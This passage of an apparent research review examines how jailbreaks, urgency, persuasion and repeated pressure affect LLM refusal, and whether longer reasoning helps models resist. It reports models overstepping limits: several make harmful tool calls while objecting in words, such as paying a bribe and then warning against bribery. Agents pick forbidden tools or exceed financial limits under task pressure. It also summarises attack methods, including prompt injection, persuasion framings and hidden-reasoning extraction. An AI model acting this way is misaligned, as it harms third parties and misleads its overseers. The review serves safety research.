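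Disguising the request may also contribute to the very high success rates on commercial models. In a published GPT-5 example, the attack words the harmful request innocuously and also prompts the model to give its final answer. The wording could deceive the model and the prompt for an answer could hurry it, however long its reasoning is. If the attack worked only by distracting the model, blatant requests should succeed more often than subtle ones, but compliance of 94% to 100% leaves little room for such a difference. The refusal-component measurements better isolate the effect of reasoning length because the prompt stayed fixed, but they came from open models and did not include compliance.

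### Repeated attempts and later tests

Repeated attempts seriously weaken the evidence from the cumulative chart in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, but they cannot explain every effect of long text. Shah and colleagues compared longer inputs with additional attempts using the same total compute, and the longer inputs worked better when that total was large. Repeated attempts also cannot explain why the refusal component fell, because that measurement did not depend on finding an attempt that worked.

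A later test on other models produced much lower success rates than the original paper reported. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) used the attack from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* as a comparison for a different method, on three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The hijacking attack succeeded on 9% to 33% of harmful requests, depending on the model and test set, compared with 1% to 7% without an attack.

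The original targets were much larger models trained to reason at length, so that result is not a failed replication. If the attack depends on sustained reasoning, small chat models should resist it better. They might also comply less often because they handle the long task poorly, or because the attack had not been adapted to them. The commercial rates of 94% to 100% are a poor guide to how newer models would respond, because they come from 2025 models and the researchers informed several major developers of the weakness before publication.

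## Urgency and social pressure in requests to models

A fraudster's false deadline can make a person decide faster, but a sentence about a deadline does not take computation away from a chat model. If the sentence makes the model more likely to comply, it may do so by providing a reason to comply, as a claim of authority might.

A reasoning model could respond to urgency by thinking less. A researcher could test this by sending the same harmful requests with and without a deadline and comparing the length and content of the reasoning traces. The rescue test, which restores the usual amount of reasoning, would then show whether thinking less had increased compliance. If compliance stayed high, the deadline had worked by giving the model a reason to comply.

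No published experiment appears to have run this whole test on harmful requests, but two studies ran parts of it on ordinary questions. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), Wang, Bai and colleagues gave six open models 2,017 questions on common sense, mathematics and science, with or without a sentence saying the user was in a hurry. Nearly all the models wrote fewer tokens for the hurried user, and their accuracy barely changed on the easier questions. Urgent wording can therefore shorten a model's output, but some of the urgent sentences also asked for a quick answer, so the models may have been following an instruction.

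*Reasoning Shift* (2026) documents a real loss of deliberation, although it was caused by long surrounding text, not urgency. With the extra text, reasoning models wrote shorter traces for hard mathematics problems and checked their work less. When the researchers added an instruction to recheck the work to these shortened traces, both models they tested reached more correct answers, and the gap between the conditions with and without the long text narrowed. The instruction helped more when the researchers also removed the long text. If urgency works by reducing deliberation, models under urgency should also check their work less, and their accuracy should recover when something prompts them to check.

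### Thirty models under pressure at work

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on urgent harmful requests. They wrote 108 harmful requests of the kind an employee might make, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process or deleting emails before a court could ask for them. Each of 30 models had 21 general-purpose tools for tasks like filtering applicants and deleting files. A separate model judged whether the tool calls carried out the harm.

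Every request came in five languages and six versions, one without pressure and five with an added sentence of social pressure. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The neutral prompt described the assistant's role, and the ethical prompt added an instruction to evaluate requests carefully and refuse harmful ones. These combinations produced 194,400 trials.

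| Pressure added to the request | Harmful action, neutral prompt | Harmful action, ethical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.27% | 2.35% |
| Appeal to what peers do | 10.68% | 1.74% |
| Urgency | 14.03% | 2.49% |
| Wishes of a superior | 14.76% | 3.04% |
| Small extension of something already agreed | 15.02% | 3.14% |
| Claimed prior approval | 15.10% | 3.79% |

Urgency raised the rate of harmful action by 1.76 percentage points under the neutral system prompt and by 0.14 points under the ethical one. The system prompt had a much larger effect. Averaged over all the pressure conditions, the rate was 13.64% with the neutral prompt and 2.76% with the ethical one. In a regression that compared each model with itself, the neutral prompt multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.47 (95% confidence interval 6.54 to 20.10). The regression coefficients imply that urgency multiplied the odds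 by about 1.24 compared with no pressure.

The differences between the pressure conditions are also evidence against load as the explanation. An appeal to what peers do made harmful action less likely than it was with no pressure, while claimed approval made it more likely. Each condition added a single sentence, so the effects should have been similar if the sentences worked by giving the model more to process. The models were evidently responding to what the sentences said. Bonás and colleagues suggest that models may recognise some familiar manipulation tactics, but they did not test this. Claimed approval also gives the model false information about the request, so it may work by deception.

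The categories overlapped. At least one sentence about a superior also asked for speed, and at least one urgent sentence gave the lack of time as a reason to skip the normal procedure. An effect of urgency could therefore be partly due to the accompanying excuse.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in 6,480 trials each, while Qwen3-14B took harmful action in 46% of its trials. Five models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families account for about 70% of all harmful actions, so the urgency figures mostly reflect those five models' behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 trials in a smaller control with 11 harmless tasks, so its good score was not simply due to an inability to use the tools.

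Bonás and colleagues did not set the models' thinking effort or report how long the models reasoned. Their experiment therefore shows that the total effect of urgency was small for these requests, but not whether urgency shortened the models' deliberation.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The models could call tools as well as write, so the experiment could compare their words with their actions. In 16,822 trials a model made a substantive tool call, meaning one that contained real details and could do more than look something up. In 1,441 of those trials (8.57%), the model refused or objected in words while its tool call carried out the harm. These cases make up about 0.7% of all trials and 9% of the harmful actions.

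In one case, a user asked Qwen3-14B to bribe an environmental inspector and disguise the payment. The model called the tool to make the payment, changed the payment's description, and then warned that bribery is prohibited. When the researchers replayed the tool calls from such cases in a simulated company, 69% of them changed the company's records. A study that scored only the model's text could count many of these responses as refusals and so underestimate the attack success rate.

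The frequency is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand, and agreed with only two thirds of the judge's assignments to this category. Correcting for the judge's errors in that sample gives an estimate of 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%. The problem was concentrated in certain models. Llama 4 Scout objected while acting in half of its substantive cases, and several other models never did.

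In these cases, the model seems to have recognised the harm and complied anyway, which more deliberation would not necessarily prevent. But its warning about bribery came after the payment, so it may have recognised the problem only when describing what it had done. Asking the model to assess the request before it could use any tools would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Why other experiments found larger effects

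Urgency looked much more powerful in earlier experiments. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small chat model. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72% on requests the model would normally resist. One principle was scarcity, the idea that people value what is about to run out, which the researchers turned into a time limit. When asked to insult the user, the model complied 13% of the time if told it had unlimited time and 85% if told it had 60 seconds.

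The effect is very large but hard to attribute to lost deliberation. GPT-4o mini writes no reasoning trace and the insult was only a few words long, so the time limit had almost nothing to shorten. The model had probably learned from human text that people tend to go along with urgent requests. The researchers offer a similar explanation for their overall results and describe the study as preliminary.

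Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance with requests for help making regulated substances from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose from 54% to 63% when the researchers invoked scarcity by suggesting that the system was about to shut down.

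| Models and request | Compliance without urgency | Compliance with urgency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, insulting the user | 13% | 85% |
| Three reasoning models, regulated substances | 54% | 63% |
| 30 models, workplace harm, neutral prompt | 12.27% | 14.03% |
| 30 models, workplace harm, ethical prompt | 2.35% | 2.49% |

Model age cannot explain the whole difference in results, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini were tested in both 2026 experiments. They took harmful actions in 0% and 0.05% of the workplace trials, respectively, but each of the seven principles raised both models' compliance with the requests about regulated substances. Age may still explain part of the difference, since the follow-up reports that reasoning models are more resistant to persuasion.

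The choice of request is a better explanation. Bonás and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that were clearly wrong. Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so a little pressure was most likely to change the outcome. The insult was milder still, and it was aimed at the user who asked for it. This fits the evidence that load matters little to people when danger is obvious, but a persuasive reason would also have the most effect on a close decision. The experiments also asked for different kinds of output, and a model may be more careful about calling a tool than about writing text.

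In the 2026 follow-up, average compliance with the control prompts, which contained no persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57% for the same models and substances. Differences in ordinary context therefore changed compliance by more than the average persuasion effect of 16 percentage points, so Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the persuasion principles.

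That warning also applies to *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025), which ranked scarcity as the most influential of the same seven principles. The study used another model to reword 520 harmful requests around each principle and tested the results on six open models. Scarcity came first only on the three oldest, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and came sixth out of seven on Phi-4.

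The study had no control in which the requests were reworded without persuasion, so some of the improvement may come from the rewording alone. It also counted an attack as successful if any of the seven versions worked, but gave the original request only one try. For Llama 2, the success rate rose from 1.54% to 27.69%. If attempts were independent, seven tries at the original rate would already give about 10%:

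*1 − (1 − 0.0154)⁷ ≈ 0.10*

This way of counting does not affect the ranking of the principles, which uses an average score for how specific and useful the harmful answers were. But scarcity in this study was a theme for rewording a whole request and did not necessarily involve a deadline, so its high rank is weak evidence about the effect of urgency alone.

Meincke and colleagues sometimes found mentions of the persuasion tactic in reasoning models' traces, such as a remark that the user was trying to flatter the model. They conclude that the susceptibility lies beneath explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked with reasoning enabled. Their experiment cannot establish this because it did not run the same models with reasoning switched off. It does show that a thinking stage alone does not make a model immune to persuasion.

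### Pressure from the task itself

A deadline may influence a model more when refusing means failing its task. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a job, a safe tool that kept returning errors, and a harmful tool that could finish the job. The instructions warned the models against using the harmful tool and described its consequences. The researchers then applied increasing pressure of six kinds, including time limits and resource shortages. Each kind made models choose the harmful tool more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of cases under pressure.

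The time limit here was a real constraint as well as a sign of urgency, because waiting for the safe tool meant missing the deadline. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) interprets such behaviour as a conflict of goals, in which a model puts finishing its task ahead of the safety rules. A model could reason about that conflict at length and still choose the task. The choice also depended on how obvious the danger was. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, o4-mini chose them 59.3% of the time, up from 15.8%.

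This conflict can arise even when nobody asks for harm. In simulated financial tasks, *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found that every model refused a direct request to exceed a limit, but several exceeded it without being asked when they had a target for returns. A direct request may make the rule more noticeable, while a target gives the model a reason to break the rule without drawing attention to it. These experiments are not strictly jailbreaks, but they suggest that a deadline is more dangerous when it makes the task harder to complete than when the prompt merely mentions it.

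### Repeating a demand

Users can also apply pressure by insisting on an answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied how models yield to this pressure. They asked eight models 200 questions, then pushed a particular answer or opinion three times. Some users merely repeated themselves, while others added a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal, but none claimed a deadline.

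By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals. Of the adoptions that lasted to the final turn, 84.0% began when the user first disagreed, 9.3% at the second push and 6.6% at the third, so the models do not appear to have worn down gradually.

The difficulty of checking the user's claim mattered much more than the form of pressure. Models adopted false answers 1.3% of the time on simple factual questions, but 29.7% of the time on logic puzzles that required combining many clues. On those puzzles, they adopted the false answer in 35.5% of conversations when they could not reliably solve the problem and in 3.5% when they could. In most cases, then, the pressure did not make a model abandon an answer it could reliably reach without it.

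All of those results come from models with reasoning switched off. Yang and colleagues reran two of the models at maximum reasoning, and adoption on the difficult puzzles fell from 19.2% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude did not finish some of the hardest problems within the token limit. In the conversations it completed under both settings, adoption fell by 7.8 percentage points.

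Reasoning probably helped because it gave the models a correct answer to maintain under pressure. Before any pressure, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24.4% of the puzzles without reasoning and 98.1% with it. On personal choices, where there was no correct answer, reasoning reduced Claude's agreement with the user from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%.

The study measured changed answers and endorsements, not jailbreaks. A model also can't verify a decision to refuse the way it can verify the solution to a puzzle. The results still suggest that pressure should work best when a model is unsure whether a request is harmful, which fits the large effects Meincke and colleagues found with borderline requests.

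Wording may matter more for small models. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested false corrections, mostly on small open models, and the results varied substantially across twelve wordings. Spreading the pressure over several turns, rather than presenting it all at the end, raised Qwen 3.5 4B's adoption of the false answer by 27.3 percentage points. These models were also far easier to sway on plain facts. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 gave up 89.7% of its previously correct answers, compared with 55.4% for the 9-billion-parameter version.

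### A large request, then a smaller one

People are more likely to grant a request if they have just refused a larger one. The door-in-the-face technique uses this effect, and in the original 1975 field experiment it raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine commercial models. The smaller requests were for a negative opinion about one of a class of institutions, which models often decline to give.

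After refusing the larger request, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Three other Anthropic models became more compliant, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol became less so. All the models processed the same kind of extra exchange, so a general effect of load or fatigue would not explain why compliance rose in some and fell in others. Differences in training are a more likely cause. None of the 5,400 replies mentioned a persuasion tactic, so even the models that resisted did not seem to have recognised it.

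The technique also did not work on more practical requests. No model became significantly more compliant on questions from public safety tests that it sometimes refused, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of those questions asked for something the user could act on, such as instructions or code. Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead, and the models answered 263 of the new versions on every try without any persuasion.

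## Whether thinking longer makes a model refuse better

If jailbreaks succeed by cutting deliberation short, a model with more room to deliberate should resist them better. Researchers have tested this by varying how much a model thinks and measuring how often attacks succeed. The results depend heavily on how clear the rule the model has to apply is. Other researchers have asked whether the reasoning trace affects if the model refuses or complies, or whether the outcome is mostly determined before the reasoning starts.

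### More thinking against stronger attacks

Zaremba and colleagues ran the first large test, using o1-preview and o1-mini, the models they also used to study the "think less" attack. They varied the amount of thinking they requested and, separately, the attacker's resources, such as the length of the planted text, the number of tries or the number of instructions hidden in a web page. They did not train the models against any of these attacks.

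Most of the tasks had one right answer. In the mathematics problems, the attacker again wanted a particular wrong answer. In a browsing task, the model had to answer a question from a web page that also contained instructions to output a single word instead. With the attacker's resources fixed, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero in the mathematics tasks as the models thought more, and it reached zero in most settings of the browsing task.

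The attack's success rate did not always decline steadily. When the attacker wanted the correct result multiplied by seven, a little extra thinking made the attack more successful. The model needed some thinking to compute that answer, and it ignored the instruction only after thinking more.

These tasks are closer to indirect prompt injection than to jailbreaks, but the study also covered harmful requests. One test combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, the score averaged the worst tenth of the responses, so it reflected the three or four jailbreaks that worked best. Safety on this measure rose almost steadily as the model thought longer.

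In another test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They did not know which of five levels of thinking the model was using. At each level they continued until they found 20 prompts that worked, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Requested thinking | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful prompt |
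|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Breaking the rules took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, each average is uncertain by roughly a fifth, so the differences among the middle three levels mean little. The success rates may also exaggerate the benefit slightly, because the prompts tried at level 1 may have been stronger. They had all worked on a model that was thinking more, while those tried at level 5 had all worked on one that was thinking less. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that thinking protects a model against real jailbreaks, because people wrote the attacks and expert human judges decided whether they had worked.

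### Knowing a rule and applying it

In some tests, more thinking did not help models refuse harmful requests. An automated attacker that kept rewording a request in response to the model's answers succeeded within a few tries at every level of thinking. A simpler attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% on a reworded set, and more thinking did not clearly reduce either rate.

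Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. Many requests were for information with both harmful and legitimate uses, and the automated attacker usually began by removing any sign of a harmful purpose. The model's rules might then allow an answer that the scoring system still counted as a failure. For example, the scoring system marked down an answer that described plagiarism in general terms and ended by recommending academic integrity.

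A model can respond safely only if it can tell instructions apart from other text, someone has written suitable rules, and the model has learned those rules and can apply them to cases unlike those in its training. Zaremba and colleagues argue that extra thinking helps with applying the rules but not with the other requirements. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a country's laws more reliably with more time but cannot make a badly drafted law clear.

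More thinking should therefore help when an attack stops the model from applying a rule it knows, but not when the attack exploits a loophole in the rules. Either kind of attack could produce the same success rate, so if longer thinking doesn't lower that rate on ambiguous requests, this is only weak evidence against the idea that deliberation protects the model.

The ambiguity explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on the researchers' reading of individual answers. Even if it is correct, thinking can still help with realistic rules, since the human testers attacked such rules and found the model harder to beat when it thought more.

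The averages don't show another exception. At every requested level of thinking except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest thinking than in runs of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause this deliberately. Another possible explanation is that difficult cases make the model both think longer and fail more often, so the long thinking may not cause the failures. Either way, asking a model to think longer is different from finding that it happened to do so.

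### Enforced thinking in open models

Researchers can control thinking more directly in open models, as Wu, Xiang and colleagues did in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They tested 12 reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and set thinking budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They prompted models that finished early to continue, and when a model reached its budget, they ended its reasoning and prompted it for an answer.

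More thinking helped the models ignore planted instructions. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% with 16,000. Its success at protecting a secret contained in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt specified what to protect or ignore, so the model only had to apply the rule.

The reasoning budget made little difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000. Like Zaremba and colleagues, Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are often too ambiguous for longer reasoning to resolve.

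The rescue test offers another explanation. The requests were mostly direct, with no attack to suppress the safety check. If the check already runs almost every time (*p* close to 1), forcing more deliberation can restore very little, because the possible gain is *c*(1 − *p*). A refusal rate of 70% would then mean that the check catches about 70% of the requests when it runs (*c* ≈ 0.7), and that longer thinking does not make it catch more. The result is evidence against the idea that extra thinking improves the model's judgement of harm, but it is weak evidence on whether thinking could restore a check that a jailbreak had suppressed.

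### When the attacker can read the trace

These gains apply only to the final answer. Some services also show users the whole reasoning trace, so Wu and colleagues scored the traces regardless of the final answer. With planted instructions, the share of runs in which R1-Qwen-14B's trace stayed free of the attacker's material fell from about 90% at 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% at 16,000. For harmful requests, the models' trace scores fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

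They explain this with a simple bound. If every token carries at least a small risk *r* of being harmful, given everything before it, the chance that a trace of *n* tokens contains something harmful is at least:

*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

As an illustration, take a risk of one in 10,000 per token. The bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The direction of the trend is partly built into this measure, because extending a trace can add harmful text but cannot remove any. The size of the decline is still informative, but it does not show that the models' judgement got worse. A trace that mentions a planted instruction in order to reject it may do no harm, because the attacker wanted to change the answer. But if a trace contains a secret, or harmful instructions that the model worked out before refusing to give them, anyone who can read the trace can see that content.

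Hiding the trace only partly solves this. In a 2025 competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that can use tools while thinking are also at risk even if nobody sees the trace, because a tool call takes effect before the answer. When Wu and colleagues simulated such tools, the share of runs in which a Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its thinking budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This resembles the cases in which models objected to a harmful request after carrying it out, when deliberation could no longer prevent the action.

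### Why extra thinking helps some models more

A model can apply a rule only to what it has understood. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* with their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). It predicts that extra computation at the time of answering helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. A model that already resists an attack fairly well should therefore gain the most from more thinking.

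Zaremba and colleagues found that thinking helped less against attacks that use images than against attacks that use text. In the image attacks, the attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels so that a model that reads both images and text describes it wrongly. With more thinking, the success rate of these attacks on an OpenAI vision model fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level shown.

McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of a model with different amounts of training against such attacks. They repeated up to five times an instruction that conflicted with the attacker's goal, and counted how many rounds of adjustment the attacker needed. Under the stronger attack, the repetition raised the average from 6.2 rounds to 7.4 for the version with no special training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most heavily trained one. Under a weaker attack, it also raised the average for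 the lightly trained version, from 18.8 rounds to 27.2.

Repeating an instruction adds computation but is not the same as thinking. In a second experiment, the three versions were prompted to reason step by step about 200 attacked images. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for the untrained version, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by the study's threshold. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the trained versions benefited more, because one gain can pass a threshold and another miss it without the two being reliably different.

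The clearest case used a vision model built on gpt-oss-20b. Reasoning about each image for thousands of tokens made the model significantly more resistant to attacks only after the researchers had trained the part that reads images to withstand them. In one example, the retrained model mentioned a weevil's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning and named the insect correctly. The original model, which had misread the image, mentioned the snout four times, stated that it was absent and got the answer wrong.

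McDonald and colleagues did not test text jailbreaks, so their hypothesis applies to such attacks only by analogy. The analogy fits the results from models that decoded requests in unfamiliar scripts before responding, since refusal recovered more in the models that decoded accurately. It also means that a rescue test may fail either because the safety check was never suppressed or because the model is thinking about a request it has misunderstood.

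### Thinking on and off in newer models

Two evaluations from 2026 test more recent models with thinking on and off, though neither uses ordinary jailbreaks. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 15,000 questions. Half had no proper answer because information was missing or the premises conflicted, so the right response was to decline, ask for clarification or correct the false premise.

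| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly, thinking off → on | Unanswerable questions correctly declined, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high effort) | 61.3% → 76.6% | 78.5% → 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8% → 75.9% | 85.6% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 67.8% → 75.1% | 84.9% → 76.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 57.6% |

Thinking made all four models better at solving problems and worse at recognising when they should not answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 16 points in recognising this, 12.6 of them at the lowest thinking setting. Lei and colleagues did not establish the cause, but a model that is better at finding answers may also be more willing to give one when none exists.

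Declining an unanswerable question is a different skill from refusing a harmful request, which a model may be able to answer. But the results do show that thinking does not always make models more cautious. If training has mostly rewarded a model for reaching answers, the model may use extra thinking to try harder to answer.

*TrustMI* (2026) addresses refusal more directly. It describes a way to push a model's activations towards or away from trusting the user, tested on harmful agent tasks and matching harmless ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger push towards trust raised performance on harmful tasks and lowered refusals even when the model wrote a reasoning trace first, and the push did not act on the trace itself. Thinking did limit the damage from pushing the model towards distrust, which cut its score on harmless tasks by 14.6 points without thinking and by 5.0 with it.

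This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' experiment on a small DeepSeek-based model, in which a normal reasoning trace weakened an internal push but did not cancel it. The *TrustMI* experiment also gave the model four times as many tokens when thinking was on, so it does not isolate the effect of thinking.

### What the first thinking token predicts

Thinking longer can help only if the outcome is not already fixed when the thinking starts. Ri and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used four safety classifiers to label each model's answer after thinking as a refusal or compliance. They then trained a simple readout to predict that label from the model's activations at the first thinking token.

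The scores of 0.84 to 0.95 are values of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the readout gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen run that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen run that ended in compliance. A score of 0.84 means that the readout ranks 84% of such pairs correctly.

AUROC measures ranking rather than how often a yes-or-no prediction is right, so Ri and colleagues also averaged the readout's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliance, and got 76% to 88%. A readout given only the first word of the trace did little better than guessing. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, so it formed just before the thinking began.

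An accurate prediction from the activations at the first token does not prove that the model had already decided. Those activations contain information about the request, and the request influences what careful deliberation would conclude. To find out whether the trace matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens.

### How early the outcome becomes fixed

Ri and colleagues therefore sampled eight reasoning traces for each request, cut them at different points and sampled eight final responses from each shortened trace. If *q* is the share of those eight that were refusals, the researchers measured disagreement among them as:

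*continuation variance = mean of 4q(1 − q)*

The mean is over the traces. When half of the responses refuse, *q* is 0.5 and the value is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which is the maximum. When only one in 20 refuses, *q* is 0.05 and the value is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. With eight samples, fair coin tosses would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

When Ri and colleagues fixed the first fifth of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as they kept more of the trace. Responses with the same first fifth nearly always matched on whether they refused. The researchers conclude that most of the thinking follows a course already set.

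The average can hide exceptions, though. If four in five traces had completely settled outcomes and the rest were coin tosses, the average would still be only 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175. A minority of requests could stay undecided until late in the trace. This seems most likely for borderline requests, where deliberation matters most.

Continuation variance also leaves out differences between traces. Suppose half the traces for a request opened in a way that always led to refusal, and the other half in a way that always led to compliance. The continuation variance would be zero, even though the opening decided the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found requests whose outcome depended on the trace. The first fifth of a long trace may be long enough for the model to restate the request and judge it, so an outcome fixed by then could still result from deliberation.

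Switching thinking on changed a model's usual decision for at most 30% of requests. It made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both, so no model made fewer errors on both kinds. When the researchers prevented the models from ending their traces at the usual point, the extra thinking changed little.

These results suggest that a model's training determines how its thinking affects safety. The one open model that became more cautious comes from OpenAI, as do the o1 models that became harder to attack. One model is too few to establish a pattern, but in another test, higher reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b, from the same family, much better at declining harmful aims scattered through long documents. But *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that more reasoning raised compliance in a pilot on another open model, and that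 effort made no clear difference in GPT-5-mini.

The trade-off between the error rates is also not inevitable, since a developer can keep both low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled single harmful requests safely at a high rate, while its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. These results describe the finished model and do not isolate the effect of thinking.

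### Changes of stance in the text

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation. A trace may start with a plan for an answer, turn towards refusal because of a danger, then give a reason to help after all. Ri and colleagues tested whether such passages affect the outcome. They took four traces for each of 500 requests and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral.

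Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one change of stance. For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 responses at each point. In 71% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, the share of refusals did not change significantly. About three quarters of the changes happened when at least 95% of the responses were already refusals, or at least 95% were already compliant, so the model wrote as if it were reconsidering when the kind of answer it would give was almost certain.

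The method probably misses some smaller effects. With 100 responses at each point, a shift from 50% to 60% refusals would usually not be statistically significant. A passage also cannot push a model much further towards refusal when the model already refuses 95% of the time, so some passages that showed no effect may still have supported the decision the model was already likely to make. Yang and colleagues' swapped traces suggest that such support can matter when something else pushes the model towards compliance.

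A minority of passages did significantly affect the outcome, and 87% to 98% of those moved it in the direction the text suggested. Among these, a passage saying the model should refuse nearly always made refusal more likely. Real deliberation therefore occurs in these traces, but it is rare. A passage that weighs the harm is poor evidence, for anyone monitoring a model's thinking, that the weighing decided the answer.

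### Refusal that collapses at the end

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* suggests a different course of events in poorly aligned reasoning models. Their refusal signal was about as strong as that of related models that reliably refused, until it dropped at the fixed formatting tokens that close the thinking stage. The drop was larger in the deeper layers of the network.

In the same study, disabling about 3% of the attention heads that worked against refusal brought attack success rates below 10%. Two small models were then retrained on 700 examples, chosen from about 40,000 because they showed the largest drops. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31.2% to 3% in the other. Training on the full set lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1%. The small number of examples needed suggests that the models could already recognise harm and had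 to learn to act on it. However, the main results do not include over-refusal rates, so some of the improvement could reflect a general increase in refusals.

It is less certain that the signal represents an intention to refuse. The researchers trained the readout on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers from harmless conversations, so the two groups differed in the harmfulness of the topic as well as in whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues showed that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The high signal in the middle of a trace may therefore mean only that the model is thinking about something harmful. In that case, the models still failed to use their reasoning, because they recognised harm throughout and complied anyway.

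Ri and colleagues' own measurements suggest how this could be consistent with the finding that the first token predicts the outcome. They measured how far apart the activations were between runs that ended in refusal and runs that ended in compliance. The gap was large at the first thinking token, small through the middle of the trace and large again at the end. The drop described in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* would produce the widening at the end, since runs that end in compliance would look like refusals until the drop. The first token might then predict whether the drop will happen.

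Nobody has tested this by taking both measurements on the same traces. The models also differed between the studies. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found little or no drop in Phi-4 and Qwen3 reasoning models, which come from two of the four families that Ri and colleagues mainly studied. But the gap between the groups followed the same pattern in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and models of that type did show a drop.

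Both accounts suggest that more thinking would often not help much, because it comes too late to change the outcome or because the model fails to use it. Stopping the thinking early in poorly aligned models made the drop smaller and raised the refusal rate, consistent with the results of *SafeChain*.

### Early decisions and correct ones

The four models in Ri and colleagues' main experiments have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. A check on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 found the same early separation between refusals and compliance, but that model is still probably far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models may make more use of their thinking. The o1 models gained from it, although the published tests did not examine their internal activations.

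Ri and colleagues also say that they did not study jailbreak attacks directly. Most of their harmful requests came from a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, so the results cover attacked inputs. But they did not compare the same request with and without the attack, so it is unclear whether the attack changed the early signal, prevented the thinking from correcting it, or did neither because the model would have complied with the plain request too.

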